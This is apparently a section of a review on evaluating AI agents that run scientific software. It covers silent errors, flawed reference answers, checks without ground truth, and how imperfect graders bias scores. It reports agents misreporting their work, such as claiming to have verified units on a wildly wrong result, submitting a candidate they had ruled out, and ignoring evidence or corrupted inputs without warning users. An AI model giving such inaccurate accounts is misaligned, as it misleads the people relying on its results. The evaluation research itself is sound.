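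Reduced guidance lowered the workflow scores of six of the seven models. The seventh, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained two runs, a difference small enough to be chance. The strongest models fell from 24 to 21, and each of those drops could also be chance, particularly since the 24 runs cover only eight different workflows. The decline across six models is stronger evidence of an effect than any one of these small drops.

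The kind of failure also changes between single tasks and workflows with reduced guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon together failed nine single tasks, six because they violated the required format or rules and three because the physics was wrong. In the workflows with reduced guidance, all six failures of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were scientific errors, in which the agent either made a wrong physical choice or carried out the right one incorrectly.

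The less capable models failed for more mixed reasons, which a single pass rate does not show. Across both prompt versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 90 single-task runs. Of these failures, 42 were scientific errors and 44 were operational errors, meaning incorrect use of software or violations of format and rules. The other six models failed 154 such runs, of which 71 were timeouts, 55 were operational errors and 27 were scientific errors.

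Zhang and colleagues found that single tasks predict fairly well how models rank on workflows. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.93 with full guidance and 0.92 with reduced guidance. The single tasks took about 2% of the computing time. This is a good argument for using single tasks to compare models, though it rests on seven models. The correlations don't show that single tasks measure how often a workflow ends in a silent error, because two models can keep the same order while both do much worse on workflows.

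### Choices that change the answer

The drop in performance with less guidance makes it hard to decide how much a prompt should specify. If the prompt names the method and every important setting, the agent has little room to misuse the software, and the evaluation mostly measures whether it follows instructions. But if the prompt leaves all of this out, the task may have several valid answers, and the grader will fail agents that choose a different one from the designer's.

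Li and Ho (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *GeneBench* by using simulated genetics data. Their prompts specify the quantity to estimate but not the method. They built each problem around decision points, which are choices where a plausible wrong option changes the later analysis or the final answer, and where a careful analyst could find the right option from the data provided. Opening a file or adjusting a minor parameter doesn't count. The 103 problems have between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6.

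One problem concerns LDL cholesterol, the kind that doctors treat with drugs called statins. The agent gets data on 520 people invited to a study and has to find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest effect on their untreated cholesterol. There are three complications:

- Statins lower the measured cholesterol of the people who take them. For 100 people, a second file gives an earlier measurement without treatment, and the agent should use these to estimate the untreated level of the rest.
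- Only some of those invited came to the clinic for the blood test, and people with high cholesterol were more likely to come. The agent should give more weight to the kinds of people who mostly stayed away. If only a quarter of a group came, each of them should count as four.
- Two variants have faulty data, and each fails a different standard quality check. The agent should run both checks and remove the two variants.

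The correct analysis identifies variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 milligrams per decilitre per copy and an average untreated level of 123.09. An agent that excludes people on statins, or treats the missing data as random, also gets a variant, an effect and an average, and these can all look plausible. GPT-5.5 passed this problem in 42.4% of its runs.

To check that only one answer is defensible, Li and Ho repeated each analysis with plausible wrong choices, including shortcuts they had seen in agents' transcripts, and confirmed that the results fell clearly outside the tolerance. This closely resembles steps 2 and 3 above. They also varied the quality-check thresholds within reasonable limits and required the graded outcome to stay the same, so that an agent wouldn't fail because of an arbitrary cutoff.

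Li and Ho's reference answer is the estimate that the correct method gives on the data the agent sees, not the value used in the simulation. The two can differ by chance. If someone simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and gets 54 heads, the best estimate of the probability of heads from those tosses is 0.54, and a grader that accepted only 0.5 could fail a correct analysis.

Such tests can't prove that an answer is unique, because they cover only the alternatives that someone thought of. In April 2026 Li and Ho wrote that they had verified that each of their 103 problems had a single defensible answer. By June they had withdrawn three for fatal flaws and substantially redesigned another 54, partly to make them harder. They had also added 29 new problems.

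*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes this revised set of 129 problems, 82 of which were reviewed by outside experts. In one problem, the reference answer was supposed to come from a standard method for comparing the genetics of two traits, but the program used the wrong kind of fit and the wrong number of variants, so an agent that applied the method properly could have failed. In another, the grader required every stretch of DNA to have one definite ancestry, but the reviewer pointed out that weighting the possible ancestries by their probability was also defensible. Li and Ho corrected the program in the first case and broadened the grading criteria in the second.

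They also point out that unforeseen alternatives add up quickly in a long analysis. Suppose that at each of three steps, 20% of competent analysts make a valid choice the designer didn't consider. If every such choice changes the answer, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of valid analyses will pass. The benchmark would look difficult even if every agent's analysis were valid.

As of 30 June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had the highest score on GeneBench-Pro, 31.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company, scored 16.0%. All three predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% on the original benchmark but only 12.0% on GeneBench-Pro, so scores depend at least as much on the choice of problems as on the choice of model.

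These scores are only indirect evidence about software misuse, because the problems don't depend on specialised programs and most of the decision points concern statistics. But a designer could use the same method to build a chemistry task around the choice of spin multiplicity or basis set, with evidence in the input files that rules out the tempting default.

### When the reference answer is wrong

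Whoever writes a reference workflow is also using scientific software, and can make the same silent errors as an agent. Tu and colleagues looked for such errors with BenchGuard, a tool they released in April 2026. It gives a language model the task's instructions, the reference program, the grading script and a description of the computing environment, and asks it to find errors in them and contradictions between them.

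They ran it on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. In one task, the agent had to compute the correlation between gene length and average activity across protein-coding genes. The reference program first removed some genes based on their total activity, a step the instructions didn't mention. An agent that used all the genes, as instructed, would get a different correlation.

In another task, agents had to find genes whose activity differed between patients and controls. The reference program included sex as a covariate, meaning that it adjusted for differences between men and women before comparing the two groups. This is often good practice, and an experienced analyst might do it unprompted. But the instructions didn't include this step, so an agent that followed them and compared the groups without adjusting for sex would fail. Independent experts had separately revised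 both tasks to remove the ambiguity.

A third reference program dropped two samples, though the instructions did not mention excluding any. All five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged this, and the experts had missed it. Tu and colleagues call it a possible defect because the exclusion may have been justified. They also flagged a task whose instructions ask for a filter on adjusted p-values, while the reference program filters only by the size of the difference. If they are right, the grader fails agents that apply the p-value filter and passes agents that omit it.

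The experts' revisions to the 50 tasks covered 24 separate issues, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous information in the instructions. The five auditors found 20 of the 24 between them, and the best single auditor found 13. The whole audit cost less than $15.

It also produced a lot of noise. Of the auditors' 383 findings, 272 matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in less than an hour and judged that 24 were probably real. Several auditors had reported the same problems, so the 24 findings concerned only five tasks. An evaluator can easily spare an hour for this review, but should not let the auditor rewrite the tasks by itself.

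The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, even though nine subject experts had helped check the original. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference program used. After the creators repaired the benchmark, the scores of small open models moved in both directions. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while the score of a specially trained version of the same model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure. Wrong references had evidently caused the grader to reject some valid work and accept some invalid work.

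This kind of audit works best when two documents are inconsistent. If the person who wrote the reference program relied on an unsuitable default, and that default appears in neither the instructions nor the grading script, there is no inconsistency to find. A second person who builds the reference independently, ideally with a different program, is more likely to expose the error, as happened when five research groups compared their simulations of simple liquids.

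## Checking a run when no reference answer exists

Evaluators who test agents on open research often have no reference answer. Several checks still work because they compare a result with physical limits, other runs or the intended procedure. The table applies them to the electrolyte job, which takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor in Park and colleagues' set-up. Its estimates of what each check requires are rough.

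| Check | In the electrolyte job | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Units and range | Compare the density with that of similar liquids | Almost none |
| Conservation | Switch off the temperature control briefly and watch the total energy | Minutes |
| Convergence | Repeat with a shorter time step or a larger box | One or more full runs |
| Known relation between inputs | Analyse the lithium ions in two groups | Seconds, or a second full run |
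| Known case | Simulate a liquid with a measured diffusion coefficient | A full run |
| Second program | Rebuild the job without LAMMPS | A full run and days of someone's work |

### Range checks and conservation laws

A dimensional check confirms that a formula gives the right kind of quantity, such as an energy or a speed. It doesn't catch a mix-up between kilojoules and kilocalories, because both are units of energy. A range check tests whether the value is physically plausible.

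*AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate a black hole's Eddington ratio, which is its brightness divided by the brightness at which its light would push infalling gas away. The agent reported about 560 instead of roughly 0.5, and added a note that it had checked the formula and the units. A rule that flagged any ratio above 10 would have caught the error. The study ran this agent under a deliberately overtrusting policy, so the case doesn't show how common such errors are.

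Paimon applies a range check to every structure file, using ordinary code without a language model to flag any two atoms closer than 0.55 Å. The shortest chemical bond, in a hydrogen molecule, is 0.74 Å, so a valid structure should never trigger the warning. Most range checks need much wider limits to avoid rejecting the surprising results that research sometimes produces, but wider limits also let moderate errors through.

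Conservation laws provide a stricter check, and Kumar and colleagues list the conservation of energy and momentum among the conditions for a valid molecular dynamics simulation. In the electrolyte job, the temperature control constantly adds and removes energy, so the evaluator must switch it off for a short test. The total energy should then fluctuate slightly around a constant value. With the usual method for moving the atoms, the fluctuation grows with the square of the time step, so halving the step should cut it to about a quarter. A steady drift suggests that the step is too long or the forces are being computed inaccurately. But a simulation with the wrong force model can also conserve energy, as long as it accurately computes the motion those forces produce.

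Counting reads is a similar check in bioinformatics. If the sequencing laboratory delivered 40 million reads and the first program in the pipeline reports only 10 million, 30 million are missing, even if the rescaled table looks normal later.

### A convergence test

The agent system in the University of Michigan's *DREAMS* runs convergence tests before its main DFT calculations. It raises the cutoff energy, compares each result with one from a very strict setting, and picks the lowest cutoff that agrees within 1 millielectronvolt per atom. It applies the same test to the other main setting, which controls how finely the program samples the electrons' wave patterns.

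The numbers below are invented. The cutoff is in rydbergs (Ry), a unit of 13.6 electronvolts.

| Cutoff (Ry) | Energy above the 120 Ry result (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 31.0 |
| 50 | 9.5 |
| 60 | 2.4 |
| 70 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0.2 |

The agent should choose 70 Ry. At 50 Ry, the error would be 9.5 meV per atom, which is tiny compared with the total energy but can still ruin a comparison. One of the system's test problems was to find where a carbon monoxide molecule prefers to sit on a platinum surface. The answer is a difference between two calculations, and for one common DFT approximation it came to 108 meV. If each calculation has 12 atoms that behave like those in the table, and one uses 50 Ry while the other uses 70, the mismatch adds (9.5 − 0.6) × 12 = 107 meV, about as much as the difference being measured. If both use 50 Ry, most of the error cancels.

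The settings also have to differ enough for a change in the result to show. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doubled the number of optimisation sweeps from 40 to 80 before it accepted an energy. Going from 40 to 42 would have proved little, because a slowly improving result barely changes in two sweeps.

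Convergence shows only that finer settings would not change the answer much. The bilayer calculation without a van der Waals correction would pass a convergence test, because its energy converges even though the spacing between the layers is wrong.

### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic testing compares two runs whose inputs differ in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. Nobody has to know either output in advance. Rotating a molecule, for example, can't change its energy. If the computed energy changes noticeably, the integration grid is probably too coarse. The grader in the previous section's example missed this error.

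A metamorphic test can also catch the wrong "com" option in Park and colleagues' lithium scripts. The mean-squared displacement is an average over ions, so if the evaluator splits ten ions into two groups of five and analyses each group, the average of the two results must equal the result for all ten. The "com" option breaks this relation because it subtracts the drift of whichever group is being analysed. For independent ions, this removes a tenth of the mean-squared displacement in a group of ten and a fifth in a group of five.

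Suppose the true diffusion coefficient is 2.0, in units of 10⁻⁶ cm² per second:

| How the ions are analysed | Correct script | Script with "com" (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Two groups of five, averaged | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| One at a time, averaged | 2.0 | 0 |

The last row is exactly zero because a single ion never moves relative to its own centre of mass. The evaluator can compute all three rows from the stored trajectory in seconds, and the disagreement shows that there is an error even if nobody knows the right answer is 2.0.

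The test misses any error that affects every row equally. If the agent divided the slope by four instead of six, every value in the correct column would be 3.0 and the relation would still hold.

Deng and colleagues used symmetry in a similar way. One of their tasks was to calculate how electrons spread out in a symmetrical trap, so the density had to be the same on both sides of the centre. One agent without their checks produced a lopsided, oscillating density because its calculation had not converged. Another made the trap much too deep, which squeezed the electrons into a small region. A symmetry check can expose the first error but not the second, because a symmetrical trap of the wrong depth still gives a symmetrical density. Deng and colleagues' own system also got the trap depth wrong, but it caught the mistake by comparing the script with a list of requirements that people had written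 for the task.

All the models tested completed more tasks correctly with these checks. But the comparison covered only five tasks and doesn't separate the effect of the physical tests from that of the handwritten requirements, which come close to giving the agent a reference answer.

### Known cases and second programs

Running a case with a known answer through the same pipeline tests every step, including the unit conversions and the final analysis. Deng and colleagues' agent, for example, shrank the problem until an exact method could solve it, then compared its own answer with the exact one.

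A test case with a known answer has to resemble the real problem. The University of Michigan team compared its system with two others, MDCrow and ChemGraph, on a simple lithium crystal. All three completed every step and came within 0.55% of the expert's value. On the platinum problem, MDCrow completed 29% of the steps and produced no result. ChemGraph completed 57%, overwrote some of its own intermediate files and gave an answer that was off by 389%. The lithium crystal needed too few steps to expose either weakness.

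Checking a result with a second program or method takes more work, and the check is less useful the more the two have in common. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) compares an agent's LAMMPS results for aluminium with those from LAVA, a separate Python toolkit that can also use LAMMPS. If both use the same program and force model, agreement suggests that the agent wrote a sound script and analysed the results properly, but it doesn't test the force model. The five research groups described earlier used eight different programs, so their comparison was much better at finding mistakes in any one program, though they too shared force models.

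On the platinum problem, the Michigan system agreed with a human expert to within 0.2%. Both found that carbon monoxide prefers a hollow between three platinum atoms. The team then examined bond lengths and electric charges by hand and found support for the same site. In experiments, however, the molecule sits on top of a single platinum atom, a known puzzle among chemists because the usual DFT approximations predict the wrong site. The agent and the expert used the same approximations, and the bond lengths came from those same calculations, so the comparison is good evidence that the agent can do the expert's job but no evidence that the answer is right.

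### When repeated runs agree

An evaluator can also run the same agent several times, which takes no expertise. If the answers differ, at least some are wrong or the task leaves an important choice open.

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave four research problems to CMBAgent, an open-source system of cooperating agents for astrophysics, and ran each problem five times. In one problem, its five estimates of the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy ranged from 10¹⁰ to nearly 10¹³ times the mass of the Sun, so comparing them would have shown that something was wrong.

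Another problem used exploding stars to measure the expansion of the universe. Four runs finished, and their estimates of the share of dark energy were nearly identical and close to the published value. All four also reported a value for the present expansion rate as if it came from the data, but the data could not determine it without a separate measurement of how bright such explosions are. Rawat and Flek describe the expansion rate as the system's unauthorised addition, but the prompt they print includes a request for it. The failure was that the user got no warning in any of the four runs, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

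Zhang and colleagues ran three models five times on each of 20 tasks, and their results suggest that comparing runs becomes less useful as models improve.

| Model | Failed runs (of 100) | Failures on tasks where all five runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 5 |

For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 of the 38 failures were on tasks that it sometimes passed, so repeated runs could have raised suspicion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that was true of only two of its seven failures. If its failures were independent, with a 7% chance each time, all five runs of a given task would fail about twice in a million. Yet this happened on one of the 20 tasks, the one with six atom types, where all 15 trials across the three models made the same mistake. Because that task accounts for five of each model's failures, the trend across models needs confirming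 on a larger set of tasks. More generally, repeated runs can expose errors that occur by chance, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Reading scripts and transcripts

A reviewer who reads the script can catch errors that don't show in any output, if they know what the script should contain. In Park and colleagues' human review, three people independently examined each of 50 LAMMPS scripts, ran the simulation, and then agreed on how serious any errors were. Reading a full transcript takes longer. Park and colleagues found it more laborious to classify the errors of the single agent, which left one long record, than those of Paimon, which splits the work into bounded subtasks.

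Paimon's review panel does this while the job is still in progress. Two copies of GPT-5 read the history of each subtask and vote separately. Apart from the vote for fabricated results described earlier, which fails the subtask outright, they have three options:

- **Pass:** the work follows the instructions, and the reviewer found no error.
- **Concern:** something may be wrong, such as an output file that the agent never inspected.
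- **Reject:** there is a definite error.

The work goes back with an explanation if any reviewer votes "reject" or more than half vote "concern". With two reviewers, a single "concern" vote is exactly half, so the work passes. An evaluator who cares more about silent errors than about wasted time could lower the threshold for "concern" votes.

The panel had a manual page to help it catch the missing "virial" keyword, but no page would have helped with the six atom types. A reviewer with the same misconception about atom types as the agent would have nothing to correct it, and a model from another company may well have that misconception too. Testing a reviewer on deliberately planted misuses would show which errors it misses.

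### Paimon's gated evaluation

To measure what such additions achieve, Park and colleagues needed hundreds of runs of the electrolyte job. Each run takes twelve hours, so 300 runs would take 3,600 hours of graphics-processor time for every version of the system. They avoided that computing time with a gated evaluation, which splits the job into five stages and checks the agent's work at the end of each. The agent stops if it fails a check; otherwise it receives a stored simulation output and continues from there.

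| Stage | What the gate checks |
|---|---|
| Build the liquid | Composition, box size, forces and the distance between lithium ions |
| First equilibration, with heavy hydrogen | The LAMMPS script |
| Second equilibration, with normal hydrogen | The LAMMPS script |
| Main simulation | The script and the chosen starting frame |
| Analysis | The diffusion coefficient |

The last gate can be extremely strict because every agent analyses the same stored trajectory and the prescribed analysis gives one number. The gates check whether the agent carried out a given procedure correctly, not whether that number matches the true diffusion coefficient of lithium in the liquid, which remains unknown.

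The basic version completed all five stages in 29.7% of 300 runs. Park and colleagues then made three successive additions. They first had agents pass data to each other in a shared file format with notes on how to read it, which ended the misread logs described earlier. They then added the review panel, and finally records of earlier successful runs to use as examples. With all three, the success rate reached 74.7%. Letting the models reason for longer raised it to 90.0% (95% confidence interval 83% to 94%), but that figure comes from 100 runs on a single solvent.

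The review panel had the clearest effect on silent errors. Some runs reached the last gate but failed it with a diffusion coefficient within a factor of two of the reference, close enough for a user to believe. When Park and colleagues added the panel, these failures fell from 17.8% to 7.5% of the runs that reached the last gate.

Even a 90% success rate would fall to about 66% (0.9⁴) on a job with four times as many stages of the same difficulty.

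A language model checked the scripts at the gates against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and its verdicts matched human grading on all 84 scripts that people also graded. In the separate tests of the LAMMPS-writing agent, the automatic verdicts matched human grading in all 50 cases. The people in those tests graded without the list, so they could have noticed a serious error that it left out. These are good results, but with 84 matches in 84, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 4%. The rate at which the model accepts faulty scripts is less certain, because only the faulty scripts in the sample count towards it. If 20 of the 84 were faulty, for example, the model could be missing up to 17% of faulty scripts.

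Eight of the 30 complete runs had a benign or silent error, and the gates would have covered only four of these. The other four reported a poor straight-line fit without extending the simulation. The gated evaluation can't test whether an agent would extend a simulation when needed, because every agent receives a trajectory that is already good enough. It also counts a fourth simulation as a failure, so an agent that submitted an extra run to check convergence would lose the point. And if the prescribed procedure were unsuitable for a solvent, an agent that followed it would still pass every gate.

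### Agents that ignore their own evidence

Transcripts can also show how an agent reached its answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from LAMMPS simulations to identifying unknown compounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

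For about 620 of the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and conclusion, then drew links between them. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to anything later in the transcript. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of transcripts and made a claim without testing it in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

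An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectrum. It simulated the spectrum of its leading candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote that this ruled the candidate out, but then attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the same candidate.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% figure counts every transcript in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. If an agent collects 20 results and has a 5% chance of leaving each one unused, 64% of its transcripts will be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate, 81%, but it also performed best and tended to make the most tool calls. The rate was higher in routine workflows, where agents did well, than in tasks that required them to test hypotheses. Ignored evidence is therefore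 a reason to check a run more closely, but it is a poor measure of whether the result is wrong.

The labelling may also inflate the figure. Three experts reviewed the model's labels on 25 transcripts and agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But they mostly judged labels and links that the model had produced, and evidence counts as "ignored" when a link is missing. The model was instructed to omit any link it was unsure of, and it processed the transcript in short overlapping sections, so it could miss that the agent used a piece of evidence much later.

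Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone can't repair these habits. In their statistical model, the choice of harness explained only 1.5% of the variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability. Paimon's results seem to contradict this, since its rise from 29.7% to 74.7% came entirely from changes outside the language model. But Ríos-García and colleagues compared two minimal harnesses without reviewers. Paimon also had a written procedure to follow, which a reviewer can enforce much more easily than it can supply a good hypothesis.

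All three models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, so Science News is not quite right that agents built on such models remain to be tested. It ignored evidence in only 35% of its transcripts, but it had the highest rate of untested claims, 72%.

### How seldom the agent reports a problem

Many of these checks would be less urgent if agents reliably flagged doubtful results. Rawat and Flek judged that CMBAgent failed to do so on all four of their research problems. In one run of the galaxy problem, the agent mentioned that its error region was elongated, a sign that the data could not determine both unknowns, but it did not point out in any run that its answers were physically implausible. In one run of a problem about planet sizes, it reported without comment an estimate stuck at the edge of the permitted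 range, which usually means that the range is wrong.

They also gave the system 14 shorter tasks with CAMB, a program that calculates patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They compared three set-ups and ran each task ten times in each, for 420 runs in total. Without CAMB's documentation, the agent had broadly correct settings but produced the wrong curve in about 47% of runs. With the documentation, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1.

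Even then it scored only 0.09 on one task, largely because most runs kept CAMB's default of multiplying its output by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is larger for finer patterns. At ℓ = 1000 the factor is about 160,000, so a simple range check would have caught the error.

This is weak evidence about current agents. The short tasks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The judgement about warnings rests on about 15 completed runs of one system, and Rawat and Flek did the rating themselves. Paimon did better on its electrolyte job, where six of the seven runs with a poor fit extended the simulation or warned the user. But Paimon had an explicit criterion for the fit and was told what to do below it, while CMBAgent had to recognise the problem unaided. Evaluators can test whether that explains the difference by giving the same agent the same problem with and without a written criterion.

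## How undetected errors raise a measured score

An evaluation's score is the share of runs that its grader passes. When a grader misses a silent error, it counts the run as a success, and the agent looks more capable than it is. Graders also fail some valid runs, which lowers the score, so a score can be close to the true success rate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

### A small model of the score

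Suppose a share p of an agent's runs is valid, a share s is silently wrong and a share l fails loudly, so that p + s + l = 1. The grader passes silently wrong runs at the false acceptance rate a and fails valid runs at the false rejection rate r. If it fails every loud run, the measured score is

m = (1 − r)p + as

The true score is p, so the bias is

m − p = as − rp

Silent errors that slip through raise the score by as, and valid runs that the grader rejects lower it by rp.

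Park and colleagues' 30 runs of the electrolyte job with a single GPT-5 agent give real shares for the model: 17 runs were valid, 12 were silently wrong and one failed loudly. A grader that rewards completion passes every run that ends with a believable number, so a = 1 and r = 0. It would report a score of 97%, although only 57% of the runs were valid.

A stricter grader, with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, would report

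0.9 × 56.7% + 0.2 × 40% = 59%

The measured score is nearly right only because two kinds of error largely cancel. On average the grader passes 2.4 of the 12 wrong runs and fails 1.7 of the 17 valid ones, so about four of its 30 verdicts are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a language model judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate shifted by only four percentage points even though 24 individual verdicts were wrong.

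The errors cancel only if a × s = r × p, which for this grader means two valid runs for every silently wrong one. The score is too high when the ratio of valid to silently wrong runs is lower than this, and too low when it is higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for a grader with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, which overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. An imperfect grader therefore tends to make weak and strong agents look more alike.

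### Comparisons between agents

Paimon's own 30 runs of the full job had 22 without errors, 4 with benign errors and 4 with silent ones. Counting the benign runs as valid, the two graders would report:

| System | Truly valid | Completion grader | Grader with a = 0.2, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57% | 97% | 59% |
| Paimon | 87% | 100% | 81% |

The true gap is 30 points, but it measures 3 points under the completion grader and 22 under the stricter one. Paimon's valid share drops to 77% if whoever uses the numbers never sees the warnings that came with three of the benign runs.

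The true shares are also uncertain because 30 runs is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 39% to 73% for the single agent and 70% to 95% for Paimon. Park and colleagues also warn that the comparison does not show that multi-agent systems are generally more reliable. The single agent used only 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens as Paimon.

A loose tolerance can also hide an improvement. In the gated evaluation, among runs that reached the last gate, adding the review panel raised the share that passed by 14.8 points. Failures within a factor of two of the reference fell by 10.3 points. A grader that accepted anything within a factor of two would have passed those near misses with or without the panel, and so would have measured an improvement of only 4.5 points.

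Rankings can even reverse. Suppose a grader never fails a valid run but passes half of the silently wrong ones:

| Agent | Valid | Silently wrong | Loud | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 5% | 72.5% |

Agent A does more valid work, but Agent B scores higher because most of its failures are silent. With these shares, B outscores A whenever the grader accepts more than 29% of silent errors.

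Apparent progress between model generations can be misleading for the same reason. In the niobium impact task described earlier, a completion grader would have scored the older models at 4% and the newer ones at 30%, although none of the newer models' scripts was correct.

Newer models don't always fail more quietly, though. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) gives agents a simulator that lacks some of the relevant physics. At default settings, most agents confidently reported wrong physical properties, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reported correct ones. The Claude 5.5 models were correct only with long reasoning, so s can depend on the effort setting as well as the model.

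### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows a and r, the model can be run backwards. Loud failures are visible, so l is known and s = 1 − l − p. Substituting this into the formula for m gives

m = (1 − r − a)p + a(1 − l)

and therefore

p = (m − a(1 − l)) / (1 − r − a)

For the single agent, the formula gives (0.59 − 0.2 × 0.967) / 0.7 = 0.567, which is the true share. When there are no loud failures, the formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders.

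The correction becomes unstable when a + r is close to 1, because it then divides by a number near zero. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a 5-point error in m becomes a 7-point error in p. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the same error becomes 25 points. For the completion grader, the denominator is exactly zero. The grader's score is 1 − l whatever the value of p, so no correction can recover the share of valid runs.

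The evaluator has to estimate a and r separately, because the overall share of correct verdicts does not show the direction of the bias. The stricter grader in the example gets about 86% of its verdicts right. It would report 70% for the single agent if all its errors were false acceptances, and 43% if they were all false rejections. The evaluator needs runs that experts have confirmed as valid to estimate r, and runs known to be silently wrong, which can include seeded misuses, to estimate a. Lee and colleagues point out that separate rates stay usable when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the grader treats right answers and wrong answers as it did before.

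Loud failures should not count towards *a*, the share of silent errors that the grader passes. In the ranking example, this share is half for both agents. But the grader passes 12.5% of all A's invalid runs and 45% of all B's, so a rate that included loud failures and was measured on one agent would be badly wrong for the other.

Even a sound correction needs a lot of data. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty, and adjusting it for loud failures gives the following for the single agent, assuming a = 0.2 and r = 0.1:

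| Runs graded | Expert-labelled runs of each kind | 95% margin on p |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | about ±29 points |
| 300 | 100 | about ±10 points |

The correction can produce impossible values when there are very few labels. In the catalogue study, one kind of case had only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

If experts must label runs anyway, it may be better to let them do the grading. According to Lee and colleagues, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat expert grading of the same number of cases. None of the seven language-model graders they tested on human preference data qualified, although one did on a different benchmark.

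The correction also fails if the grader is more lenient with one agent than with another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models judge answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points.

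This evidence comes from exam answers by two small models, so the size of the effect may differ for scientific software. But a grader that reads an agent's report could easily be more lenient with a well-written one, so the evaluator should check a and r for each agent.

### Benchmarks that reward completion

BioAgent Bench is a real example of grading that rewards completion. Fa and colleagues gave agents ten bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the mutation behind a family's cystic fibrosis. GPT-5.1 graded each run using the expected result, the agent's result and the names of the files and folders the agent produced. Its instructions put completion of the pipeline ahead of correctness. It also recorded whether the results matched, but the main score was the share of required steps the agent completed.

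This choice was reasonable because competent analysts can do most of these tasks in different ways, and only four of the ten have outputs that allow a simple pass or fail. The score is therefore a fair measure of whether agents can run a pipeline to the end. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each exceeded 90%.

Fa and colleagues further tested GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex harness, which had completed 92.5% of the steps. They ran it four times on nine of the tasks and compared the lists it returned using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across them. Two lists of 100 genes that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

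The reported mean was 0.43, though the nine published values average 0.48. The lower figure appears to come from dividing their sum by ten, which counts the task that ran only once as zero. Overlap also varied more across tasks than the mean shows, with two tasks overlapping perfectly and two almost not at all.

Low overlap limits how many of the runs can be right. If a task has only one correct list and two runs have an overlap of 0.43, at least one of them must have an overlap of 0.72 or less with the correct list. But if several analyses are defensible, different lists may all be valid. Inconsistent naming can also lower the overlap. In a task on evolved bacteria, where the overlap was zero, the comparison required the chromosome name, position and DNA letters to match, so two runs that named the chromosome differently would have had no overlap.

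High overlap doesn't prove that the results are valid. For numerical results, Fa and colleagues measured overlap with the Pearson correlation, which averaged 0.73 over the six tasks where they could calculate it. If a wrong strand setting halved every count in one of two otherwise identical runs, the correlation between the runs would still be 1.

Fa and colleagues also corrupted the input files. The agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks but carried on anyway in at least four of those seven. In the cystic fibrosis task, where its four normal runs had agreed perfectly, it didn't notice that the family data were scrambled and produced incorrect results.

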